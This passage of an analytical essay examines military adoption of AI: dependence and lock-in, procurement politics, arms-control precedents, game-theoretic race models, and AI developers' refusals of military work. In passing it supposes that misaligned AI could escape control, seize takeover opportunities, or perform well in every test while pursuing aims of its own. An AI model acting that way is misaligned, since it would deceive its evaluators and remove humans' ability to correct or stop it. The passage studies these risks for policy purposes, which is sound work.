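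People can lose a skill without losing control if they have a reliable substitute. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and that this hardly matters because they can buy matches. Armies can't rely on AI in the same way, because an enemy will try to cut off their access to it. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. Armies therefore have their own reason to maintain the skills that AI could replace. They also have a reason to build more autonomy into drones, so that the drones can keep operating after losing contact with their operators.

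An army could try to rotate which tasks it delegates, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) finds no sure way to prevent one narrow skill from always being lost first. A sensible commander would first switch on the system that frees the most attention.

American forces have come closest to depending on AI in targeting. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) reports an official's estimate that Project Maven's image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. By that estimate, returning to the original method would require at least fifty times as much work for the same output.

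But the military may not need that output. It struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. If the figures are comparable, it could have kept up that pace without Claude, though not without Maven. Steckler also notes that the military has struggled to get favourable results from the bombing, so commanders who gave up some of this speed might have lost less than one would expect from the numbers.

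By late 2026 there was little sign that militaries were rebuilding units, training and supply around AI, which would make them more deeply dependent on it. Steckler found in August that American systems mostly helped people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is an early move towards reorganisation.

### Interests and secrecy

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) documents how quickly the suppliers have grown. In 2025 the US Army merged its 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Anduril, which makes autonomous drones and the software that runs them, has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans others in Ohio and Rhode Island. Older contractors have long spread production across congressional districts in this way to secure political support. A former senior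 director at Anduril is now undersecretary of the Army, though he has promised to stay out of most matters that affect the company.

These firms are still small for the industry. Palantir and Anduril each earned about $900 million from defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion. For now, makers and users of older weapons are among the strongest interest groups, and they slow the military's adoption of AI. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre dismissed calls for more drones because they would start "taking away from manned platforms".

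Once a programme is established, the same loyalties protect it. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone, which is poorly suited to electronic warfare, but congressional committees dissatisfied with the replacement plans have repeatedly blocked the retirement. The Army's augmented-reality headset, which uses AI to interpret a soldier's surroundings, had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023. That year, a congressman disclosed that most soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment, but the Army kept the programme and changed the contractor.

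The most instructive case comes from Steckler's time as an Army aviation officer. In 2014 the Army began pairing its Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache handled easily, and some units left theirs behind when they went to war. The Army continued the pairing until 2025. It named Steckler's squadron the top aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and published a paper praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing that the programme would end. Officers who reported success were promoted, while those who saw the failure had no good way to report it.

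None of that depended on classification. Where secrecy does apply, outsiders can't make up for insiders' silence. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls AI within national security a "double black box", because nobody can fully explain the model and outsiders can't observe the institutions that use it. Toh and Ayoub add a third box, the supplier's commercial secrets. Contractors may withhold data the military needs to test a system, and the Pentagon has removed some surveillance and intelligence-sharing contracts from public databases.

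However, secrecy doesn't always keep faults from the people who could fix them. In September 2025 an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system that Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others had built. The Army could not control what users saw or did on it. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately, and if so, the internal review worked. But outsiders can't tell how many faults go unreported.

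### Rivals and habits

A rival's response can make military AI harder to give up, even if nothing changes at home. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit that gave up the AI would need about five times as many drones to get the same number to their targets. Giving it up before the jamming began would have been much less of a loss.

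*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that this kind of competition will replace human operators step by step, because commanders will keep finding machines faster and cheaper. It expects operations to then become too complex for anyone to oversee. It makes the unusual suggestion that each country should insist that its enemies keep humans in control, since a human enemy can at least feel compassion.

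Rivals can also make AI easier to give up. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. If this works, some military AI will lose its value and armies will drop it without any treaty. The mechanism is therefore strongest for systems that an enemy can't easily fool and can't match without AI of its own. (Whether a country could afford to hold back in the first place is a separate matter.)

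Finally, early military use may make later control harder by changing what people will accept. Drone warfare before modern AI offers some evidence. Barack Obama said of targeted killings during his presidency that the machinery "started becoming too easy", and Pentagon records show operators calling people who fled a strike "squirters". More direct evidence comes from Gaza. According to press investigations that Toh and Ayoub cite, some Israeli analysts checked suggestions from the targeting system Lavender against one piece of human intelligence instead of the usual two, and others accepted them with no corroboration. The Israeli military says its analysts do verify such intelligence.

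If the reports are right, a safeguard weakened in everyday use while the official rule stayed the same. It is hard to know how much the software contributed, because armies at war have often relaxed their standards without it. American commanders still publicly defend human control, and the head of the Army's special operations told senators in May 2026 that AI is "not a replacement for human decision-making". That norm has survived nine years of Project Maven, though commanders can keep stating a norm for some time after it has stopped affecting what operators do.

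### Why adoption is slow

If lock-in came quickly, there would be little time to set limits. Steckler's evidence suggests that it will not come quickly to the US military. Steckler's report groups the obstacles into eight kinds: unsolved technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak manufacturing, testing, the difficulty of fitting new equipment into existing units, and the time humans take to approve the use of force.

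The US Army took twelve years to settle on a new fitness test. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had delivered hundreds. Most were a single model that cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. The programme produced no new doctrine, so units received the systems without guidance on how to fight with them. In 2024 the captain of a US warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen postponed an AI software update because of doubts about relying on it in combat.

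CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) also blames slow adoption on bureaucracy, purchasing rules and a dislike of uncomfortable change, and calls it a fallacy to blame ethical scruples. Both accounts count against any claim that a few more years of military use will make AI impossible to remove. They are weaker evidence about decision-support software, which doesn't need factories or catapults. Maven went from a pilot project to a central role in an air war in nine years, and most of its increase in speed came when the military added a general-purpose model to the existing system.

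Military adoption of AI may not stay slow. Steckler expects that a total war with a country such as China would remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles within weeks, but not the shortages of batteries, rare earths and cheap labour. Software would then spread faster than drones, and few people would be willing to argue for limits.

The military inertia that delays lock-in could also make it worse once it happens. Steckler describes a military that resists new methods and then clings to the ones it adopts. An army that needs ten years to adopt a system may need another ten to get rid of it, and a dangerous fault in an advanced AI might have to be dealt with sooner.

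### Bans before and after use

Supporters of early limits often cite blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely. That ban has held, but CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) compares it with many other attempts at arms control, and the overall record is much more mixed.

| Weapon | When states set the limit | Military value | What happened |
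|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1995, before wide use | Low, since armies may still dazzle an enemy temporarily | The ban has held |
| Gas | 1899, before use | Unknown at the time | The limit failed in the First World War |
| Gas | 1925, after use | Moderate | The ban has mostly held, with exceptions such as Syria |
| Bombing from the air | 1899, before aeroplanes | Very high, as it turned out | Limits failed in the Second World War |
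| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Between the wars, after use | Very high | Limits failed in the Second World War |
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1997, after decades of use | Moderate | The ban has largely held among the states that joined |

Gas is the best comparison because states tried banning it both before and after its use in the First World War. In 1899 they banned projectiles filled with gas, but not gas released from canisters, which Germany used early in the war. The ban adopted after the war worked better, partly because states by then knew what gas did and expected an enemy to retaliate with it. Even so, Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War against people who could not retaliate.

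In the table, one of the three early limits held, as did two of the three late ones. Six cases chosen for their fame cannot show how often limits hold, but they make it hard to argue that limits must come early or not at all. Military value explains the results better than timing. States gave up lasers that blind because lasers that dazzle had nearly the same effect, but they would not give up bombers. CNAS also treats military value as the most important influence on whether states want a limit. A weapon with little military value is easy to ban at any time, so the success of the laser ban is weak evidence of what would happen with AI that wins battles.

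States have occasionally given up valuable weapons that were already in service. Under a 1987 treaty, which only two governments had to agree on, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, nearly 2,700 of them. The treaty lasted about thirty years. But states can also withdraw from limits adopted after a weapon is in use. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

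CNAS gives reasons why acting early could both help and hinder control. Before a weapon is in use, armies don't rely on it, and no office or branch exists to argue for keeping it. But governments may refuse to renounce a weapon whose value they don't know, and they may not grasp how terrible it is until someone uses it. They also guess badly about how a technology will develop. CNAS thinks that early rules last longer when they concern a weapon's purpose. The laser treaty, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power or wavelength. By the same reasoning, a rule against letting advanced AI choose human targets would last longer than a rule about the size of a model.

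These precedents all differ from AI in a way that favours the lock-in argument. An army that stopped using gas lost a weapon, but it still had its maps, supply trains and staff officers. General-purpose software may become part of the planning, logistics and communications that an army would still need if it gave the software up. CNAS compares a ban on all military AI with a late-nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industrial technology, which no state could have kept once its armies travelled by rail.

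### The case for using weak systems early

The opposite view is that armies should start using AI now, while systems are weak enough for their mistakes to be survivable. If an army first uses AI in a desperate war, with far more capable systems and no experience, its first serious mistake could be unsurvivable. Early users learn how operators misread a screen, how an enemy fools a sensor, and which tests predict performance in the field. They can then write standards based on real failures.

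Hill and Gerras (2024), of the US Army War College, argue that moral objections have a dismal record of preventing terrible weapons, and that governments do better at controlling a technology once it has spread, especially when both sides of a rivalry have it. They want the United States to build AI that can make lethal decisions and to test it against the best human experts. They also want the country to be strong already when it negotiates limits, because "there is no seat at the arms control table without arms".

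The history of gas partly supports them. Diplomats who had never seen a gas attack wrote a rule with a loophole. Later diplomats, who had lived through many attacks, wrote a better one. An early limit on AI could likewise cover the systems people feared in 2026 but miss the ones that turned out to matter. It could also use up political support on tools that pose no existential risk, leaving less for when a restriction is needed.

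There is some evidence that armed forces learn this way. When drone boats running Anduril's software failed to coordinate during a US Navy exercise off California, the Navy stopped work for safety reasons. Anduril says it later fixed the problem, and it acknowledged the importance of tests that catch faults before equipment reaches the field. Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve an unmanned system from one to two years to as little as two weeks, because its soldiers, as one of them told Steckler, "simply stop using" a system that goes bad.

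But much of this learning came from exercises. Hill and Gerras ask for rigorous testing in simulated battles, which an army could do without giving any system control of force in a real battle. They make a much stronger case for testing than for deployment. Some lessons appear only in war, where learning them does the most harm.

Learning also requires somebody to collect the lessons. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff of its main weapons testing office and 80 per cent to its budget. Daniels found in August 2026 that the technology was getting ahead of the training, the testing and the rules about who has authority over it. Even when a standard exists, it may go unused. The Pentagon created a senior review for autonomous weapons in 2012, and in 2019 it disclosed that no weapon had been required to go through it.

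Militaries may also learn the wrong lessons from early use. Most failures today happen because the systems are not good enough. Toh and Ayoub report one set of figures in which Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers. An army that spent years fixing errors like these would learn to trust its AI more as the error rate fell, without learning to recognise a capable system that performs well in every test but has aims of its own.

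### Would an army switch it off?

How armed forces respond when a system goes wrong would help decide between the two views. Early use looks fairly safe if they withdraw the system promptly, but the lock-in argument becomes much stronger if they keep it because they can no longer manage without it.

The Patriot air defence system is the clearest test so far. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Humans were in the loop both times, but according to CNAS, automation was part of the reason the operators didn't understand how the system was working. After the second incident, the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

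Commanders at war switched off the Patriot, a limited automated weapon, within weeks of its first disastrous error. Its early mistakes had killed three people. This is evidence against the strongest form of the lock-in claim, though the Patriot later returned to service and several countries now depend on it.

Two features of the case made the decision unusually easy. The failures were impossible to hide, because an ally's aircraft had been shot down and its crew killed. Commanders also hardly needed the protection they gave up, because Iraq's air force never flew and the Patriot had little left to defend against. The choice would have been much harder if Iraqi bombers had been arriving every night, even after the same two errors.

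The Patriot's longer history also shows that learning from one failure may not prevent a different one. Correcting the timing error that had let the Scud through in 1991 did not prevent the opposite mistake in 2003, when the system fired at friendly aircraft.

Other withdrawals were slower and involved equipment that had disappointed its users. The US Navy grounded its Fire Scout robot helicopter for months after accidents in 2020 and decided to give it up in 2024. The Army's experiment with the Shadow lasted about a decade. Ukraine's soldiers discard drones within days, but only because they have cheap replacements. None of these armed forces had to give up a system over its possible dangers while it was winning battles, which is the choice that existential risk would force on them. Swapping one supplier's model for another's would not test this either, since the force would still depend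 on AI.

On this evidence, early military use probably does make later limits harder to impose, though the effect takes years rather than months and appears soonest with targeting and planning software. It has not made later limits impossible, and past cases do not show that late limits always fail. This is still a reason to limit AI control of force early, while the United States depends little on it and a limit would sacrifice little. It is a weaker reason to keep AI out of military offices, where a failure would be a nuisance and an army could learn from it.

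Armed forces could gather better evidence without waiting for a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over as ways to keep delegation reversible. An army could check whether it has them by turning off the AI partway through a large exercise, without warning the staff, and comparing the results with those from before it adopted the software. If the units recovered within a day or two, the army could reasonably continue experimenting. If they did worse than units had before the software was adopted, and the gap widened every year, the army could estimate how long it had left to reverse its decision.

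## Whether one country can hold back alone

A government could accept that arming advanced AI is dangerous and still refuse to hold back, because its rivals might arm theirs anyway. If it held back alone, it could lose a war it would otherwise have won, or fail to deter one. Its restraint would not remove the danger, since a rival's systems could still escalate a crisis or escape control. If the country that holds back is also the more careful one, the strongest military AI would belong to a country that tests its systems less.

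Holding back alone might increase existential risk if it leaves a country militarily weaker. Weakness can invite an attack, and a country attacked while unprepared would probably rush AI into service. Anyone who wants a country to hold back alone therefore has to show that the disadvantage is small, or that arming would add enough danger to outweigh that disadvantage.

Bogosian adds that campaigns against autonomous weapons mainly constrain democracies, because most of the campaigning happens there. Employee protests led Google to leave Project Maven, and Bogosian sees no comparable pressure on Russia or China. Such campaigns may also weaken democracies' bargaining position, because Chinese and Russian leaders who see Western engineers refusing military work can expect to catch up without signing an agreement. Bogosian objects much less to careful diplomacy aimed directly at a treaty, so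 the criticism applies more to campaigns that turn one side's engineers against military work than to a government that offers to hold back if its rivals do.

### The American strategy of January 2026

The US government has sided with the objection. The AI Acceleration Strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". Hegseth's line that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" comes from the same document.

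Several orders follow from this. The department wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and it makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". One of the seven leading projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

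The strategy does not estimate either of the risks it compares. It also says the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI. That makes the urgency harder to justify, because a country with a comfortable lead has time for more testing.

Racing could even leave American forces worse off. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that armed forces which lower their safety standards to adopt AI quickly give adversaries new weaknesses to exploit. They point out that American engineers set limits on acceptable risk even during the nuclear arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. But a power station is an easy place to be careful, since a rival gains little by building a worse one. Khlaaf and Myers West also relied partly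 on the poor performance of AI, and that part of their argument has weakened as models have improved. Their point about security has held up better, because a more capable model can still have weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. (They are not allies of the existential-risk case, which they consider speculative and blame for helping to loosen standards.)

### A payoff model

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Two countries each decide whether to arm themselves with advanced AI. Let *A* be the advantage of arming alone, *B* the harm of being the only one unarmed, and *L* the loss that each country suffers in a catastrophe. Each country that arms adds *r* to the probability of that catastrophe. The payoffs to one country are then:

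| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0 | −*B* − *rL* |
| **Country arms** | *A* − *rL* | −2*rL* |

The next table sets *A* at 10, *B* at 40 and *L* at 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Risk added by each side (*r*) | Arming alone | Being the only one unarmed | Both arming | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival arms |
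|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | −45 | −10 | Arm | Arm |
| 2% | −10 | −60 | −40 | Hold back | Arm |
| 5% | −40 | −90 | −100 | Hold back | Hold back |

With a risk of 0.5 per cent, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both end up with −10 when they could have had 0 by holding back. With a risk of 2 per cent, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. At 5 per cent, each does better by holding back even if the other arms.

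A country gains by arming against a restrained rival only if *rL* is less than *A*, which here means a risk below 1 per cent, and against an armed rival only if *rL* is less than *B*, which means a risk below 4 per cent. Two people could agree about the military value of AI and still recommend opposite policies if one puts *r* at 0.5 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. The Department of War's sentence about imperfect alignment amounts to a claim that *rL* is less than *B*. No experiment or incident so far comes close to settling whether that claim is true.

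The size of *L* matters in the same way. A government that counts only its own citizens will use a smaller *L* than someone who counts every future generation. If *L* were 10,000, the dividing lines would fall to 0.1 and 0.4 per cent.

In the middle case, whether a country should hold back depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same, and a country that sees more danger needs less trust. If the risk is 2 per cent, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will arm is below one in three. If the risk is 3 per cent, it is the better choice as long as that chance is below two in three.

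Both governments also have to see the danger at the same time. If one puts *r* at 2 per cent and its rival puts it at 0.5 per cent, the rival will arm regardless. If the more worried government understands this, it will arm as well. The less worried side in effect chooses for both, so evidence that convinced it the risk was higher could achieve more than a promise from the other side.

Even where holding back alone is the best choice, it doesn't make a country safe. At 5 per cent, a country that holds back accepts a military loss of 40 to avoid adding its own share of the risk, but it remains exposed to its rival's share. Its payoff is −90, compared with −100 if it doesn't hold back.

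### Whether a second armed country adds danger

The model assumes that each country's arming adds the same risk on top of the other's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence and reaches a bleaker result, in which the players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

The payoff model gives a similar result if the second country to arm adds no danger. When both arm, each then loses *rL* instead of 2*rL*. A country facing an armed rival can avoid the harm *B* by arming, at no extra risk, so it will always arm, even if the catastrophe is extinction. It could hold back only if it were confident that its rival would too.

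The right assumption depends on the catastrophe. In the takeover case, every army that puts weapons under AI control gives a misaligned system another opportunity, so the risks roughly add up. Runaway escalation between machines mostly requires machines on both sides, so one country's restraint might remove well over half of that risk. The bleak assumption fits a race to build a single overwhelming system, in which the danger comes from whoever finishes first. Because that race is to develop AI, keeping AI out of armies would affect it only indirectly.

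*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful about the same kind of race, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a government either pauses completely or races with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Using that figure for *r* would make restraint the best choice in the payoff table by a wide margin, but it would be a mistake because military access would account for only part of the danger from superintelligence.

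Countries may also differ in how careful they are. Suppose a careful country would add 1 percentage point to the risk by arming, and its careless rival has already added 4. By holding back, the careful country would avoid an expected loss of 10 from its own systems but suffer a military loss of 40. Its restraint would reduce the risk less than its rival's would, so it has less reason to hold back alone. This is the most persuasive version of the worry about less careful rivals, but every government can believe it is the careful one.

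### What a race does to safety

Countries choose whether to arm and how carefully to do it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the second choice for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

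A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, the team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
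|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk falls when capability matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners on safety. It also falls when the teams are less hostile. Surprisingly, risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities, including their own. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 takes a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while one ahead by 1 takes none. A team that doesn't know either capability can't tell whether a gamble is worth taking, so it takes less risk.

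With less enmity, learning about the rival can reduce the risk, as the last row shows. More competitors usually increase it. In the middle row, five teams with no information would face a 60 per cent chance of disaster instead of zero.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the model to states and adds luck, so a country with a lower score sometimes wins. In this version, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory nearly certain. Countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may still cut back on safety when they learn they are close.

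In the missile race of the 1950s, the United States built up quickly because it overestimated the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans discovered the mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Albert Einstein similarly regretted urging the United States to build an atomic bomb, and later wrote that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

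In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that their rival was only slightly ahead, and they sped up. A military AI race is probably less decisive than either kind of race in the models, since armies adopt AI piece by piece and can copy one another. If so, more openness about what each side's systems can do should usually make arming safer. Openness could still backfire if both sides came to believe that a small lead would win a war.

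A large lead doesn't guarantee safety, because the country behind may gamble on a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lagging country that is weak or only moderately hostile leaves such a technology alone unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite modelling in which a larger lead increases the risk when the countries are very hostile to each other.

Knowing that a rival has stopped is different from knowing how capable it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies whose work steadily raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. They suggest that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China. As in the payoff table, when the risk is low, each company keeps going whatever its rival does, and when the risk is high, each prefers to stop only if its rival stops too. In January 2026,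 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic expressed roughly the high-risk preference when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point. If each finds out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. They may also race forever if each believes the other is probably a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection can do harm, because each company is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

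*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that companies are more tempted to break a mutual slowdown when they can hide new capabilities for longer, because they can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Armies keep secrets better than companies do, so restraint between armies may depend on whether outsiders can check it.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

The United States has tried unilateral restraint with a weapon of mass destruction. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme. The country gave up a real capability. According to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009), both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s, and the American programme had a laboratory in Maryland and an open-air testing site at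 Dugway. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities.

The Soviet Union massively expanded its biological weapons programme instead of holding back. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the approval of the expansion to the end of 1971, months before the signing of the treaty that banned such weapons. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, and some of the factories could together have begun making thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. British and American officials confronted the Soviet government that year after a laboratory director defected. Mikhail Gorbachev denied everything, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

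The fear that a rival would cheat was justified, but the cheating seems to have gained the Soviet Union very little. Its bombers could not have delivered these weapons to any part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for its long-range missiles. American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. In the payoff model, *B* was small for the United States. It was larger for America's allies because the likely targets were in Europe and China, so a country that holds back can pass some of the danger on to others.

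American restraint does not appear to have caused the cheating. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. Zilinskas (2016) attributes its later expansion to the threats Soviet leaders perceived, the way the Soviet system bought weapons, and the ambitions of scientists (*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists promised military benefits to get support for genetic engineering. The official records of the decision are still secret, so this account relies heavily on people who worked in the civilian part of the programme.

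After Nixon's announcement, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council learned of this in early 1971, and the deception had ended by the middle of the year. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. If Soviet leaders would have expanded their programme whether or not they believed the United States had ended its own, keeping the American weapons would probably not have stopped them.

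American restraint also could not prevent Soviet accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that anthrax from a Soviet weapons laboratory killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk.

The case is good evidence that a country can safely give up a dangerous weapon if it has other ways to deter its enemies. It offers much less support for keeping all advanced AI out of the armed forces. The United States could replace biological weapons with nuclear ones, but it has no obvious replacement for software that helps with intelligence, supply and planning all at once. A smaller country without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally would have even fewer alternatives.

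### China's military use of AI

China is the rival that matters most to the United States. CNAS reports that Beijing considers AI central to modern war and sees it as a chance to disrupt American military superiority. As Chinese language models have improved, the People's Liberation Army has looked for ways to build them into its command and intelligence systems.

In *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026), the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes how the Chinese state turns progress in civilian technology into military capability through special projects, competitions and purchasing channels, then spreads the results through contracts and experiments. The Pentagon has less central control, so it relies on a few demonstration projects that the rest of the department has to copy. The institute thinks the United States could still leapfrog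 China by learning faster and replacing what does not work.

This is enough to show that China is not simply waiting to see what the United States does. It is much weaker evidence of how well Chinese systems work or how much authority they have. Language models built into command and intelligence mostly support decisions, a use that a control limit would allow the United States to match. The United States would have a stronger reason to abandon such a limit if China gave advanced AI the power to choose targets and fire.

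American officials also have to guess how far ahead or behind China is, as they did with Soviet missiles. Plans and purchases are easier to observe than performance, and an army that says it is integrating AI may be having the same trouble doing so as the Pentagon. If Washington overestimates Chinese progress, it could cut its own testing to catch up with systems that don't exist.

### Restraint that costs little

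A country can adopt AI for some military uses and not others, and the payoff model can treat each use separately. This example assumes that the rival arms fully, and it divides the middle case, with a *B* of 40 and an *r* of 2 per cent, among three groups of uses. The numbers are again invented.

| Use that a country gives up alone | Military loss | Risk it avoids adding | Expected loss avoided | Worth giving up alone? |
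|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work and logistics | 15 | 0.05% | 0.5 | No |
| Intelligence and decision support | 20 | 0.45% | 4.5 | No |
| Control of force by advanced AI | 5 | 1.5% | 15 | Yes |

Giving up everything would be a mistake here, because the country would lose 40 to avoid an expected loss of only 20. If it gave up only control of force, it would lose 5 to avoid an expected loss of 15. A control limit can therefore make sense for one country when a strict access limit does not.

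The result assumes that AI control of force has low military value and carries most of the risk. The first assumption looks reasonable for now. Steckler found that American systems mostly help people process data, and a limit on advanced AI would still permit fast defensive guns on warships, as well as drones that use narrow software to steer themselves to a target. A ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch would sacrifice even less military value, since both Washington and Beijing already say that humans should stay in control. The second assumption is less certain, because AI that only gives advice could also help start a war.

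The military loss from keeping the limit will probably grow as AI improves. In the table, a country would do better to abandon the limit once that loss exceeded 15. Jamming might make the loss reach that level sooner, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator can't receive permission. A war in which each side's machines fought faster than people could follow would make it happen sooner still.

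A country that holds back from using a capability can limit the disadvantage by staying ready to use it. Its government could test systems in simulation, work on defences against them, and tell its rivals that it will hold back for as long as they do. This would also address part of Bogosian's complaint about bargaining, since a rival would know that it could not gain a lasting lead by refusing to cooperate. The Pentagon's plan to put new models into service within 30 days would make such a policy easier, because a country that can arm quickly has less to fear from a rival that arms first. This works for software, but robot vehicles, factories and trained units take years to prepare, and a country that waited for proof of cheating before starting could be too late.

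## What happened when AI developers refused military uses

Companies' refusals of military work are the closest thing so far to a practical test of unilateral restraint with advanced AI. The stakes are lower than they would be for a country, since a company risks losing a customer rather than a war.

Google was the first to refuse. In 2018, after thousands of employees objected to its work on Project Maven, the company decided not to renew the contract and adopted principles that ruled out work on weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and Google dropped its own ban in 2025.

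In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", to brief officials on what future models might do, and to refine their models for areas that included autonomous systems. Anthropic was already a defence supplier when it refused the Pentagon's terms the following year.

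### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The fullest public record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It shows that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and that the company's terms were looser for military users than for commercial ones. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

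Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it would probably never have found out if an officer had broken the terms.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He said frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run weapons that pick and attack targets without human involvement. Such weapons might one day "prove critical for our national defense", and Anthropic had offered to help make them reliable, but the department had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent such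 surveillance.

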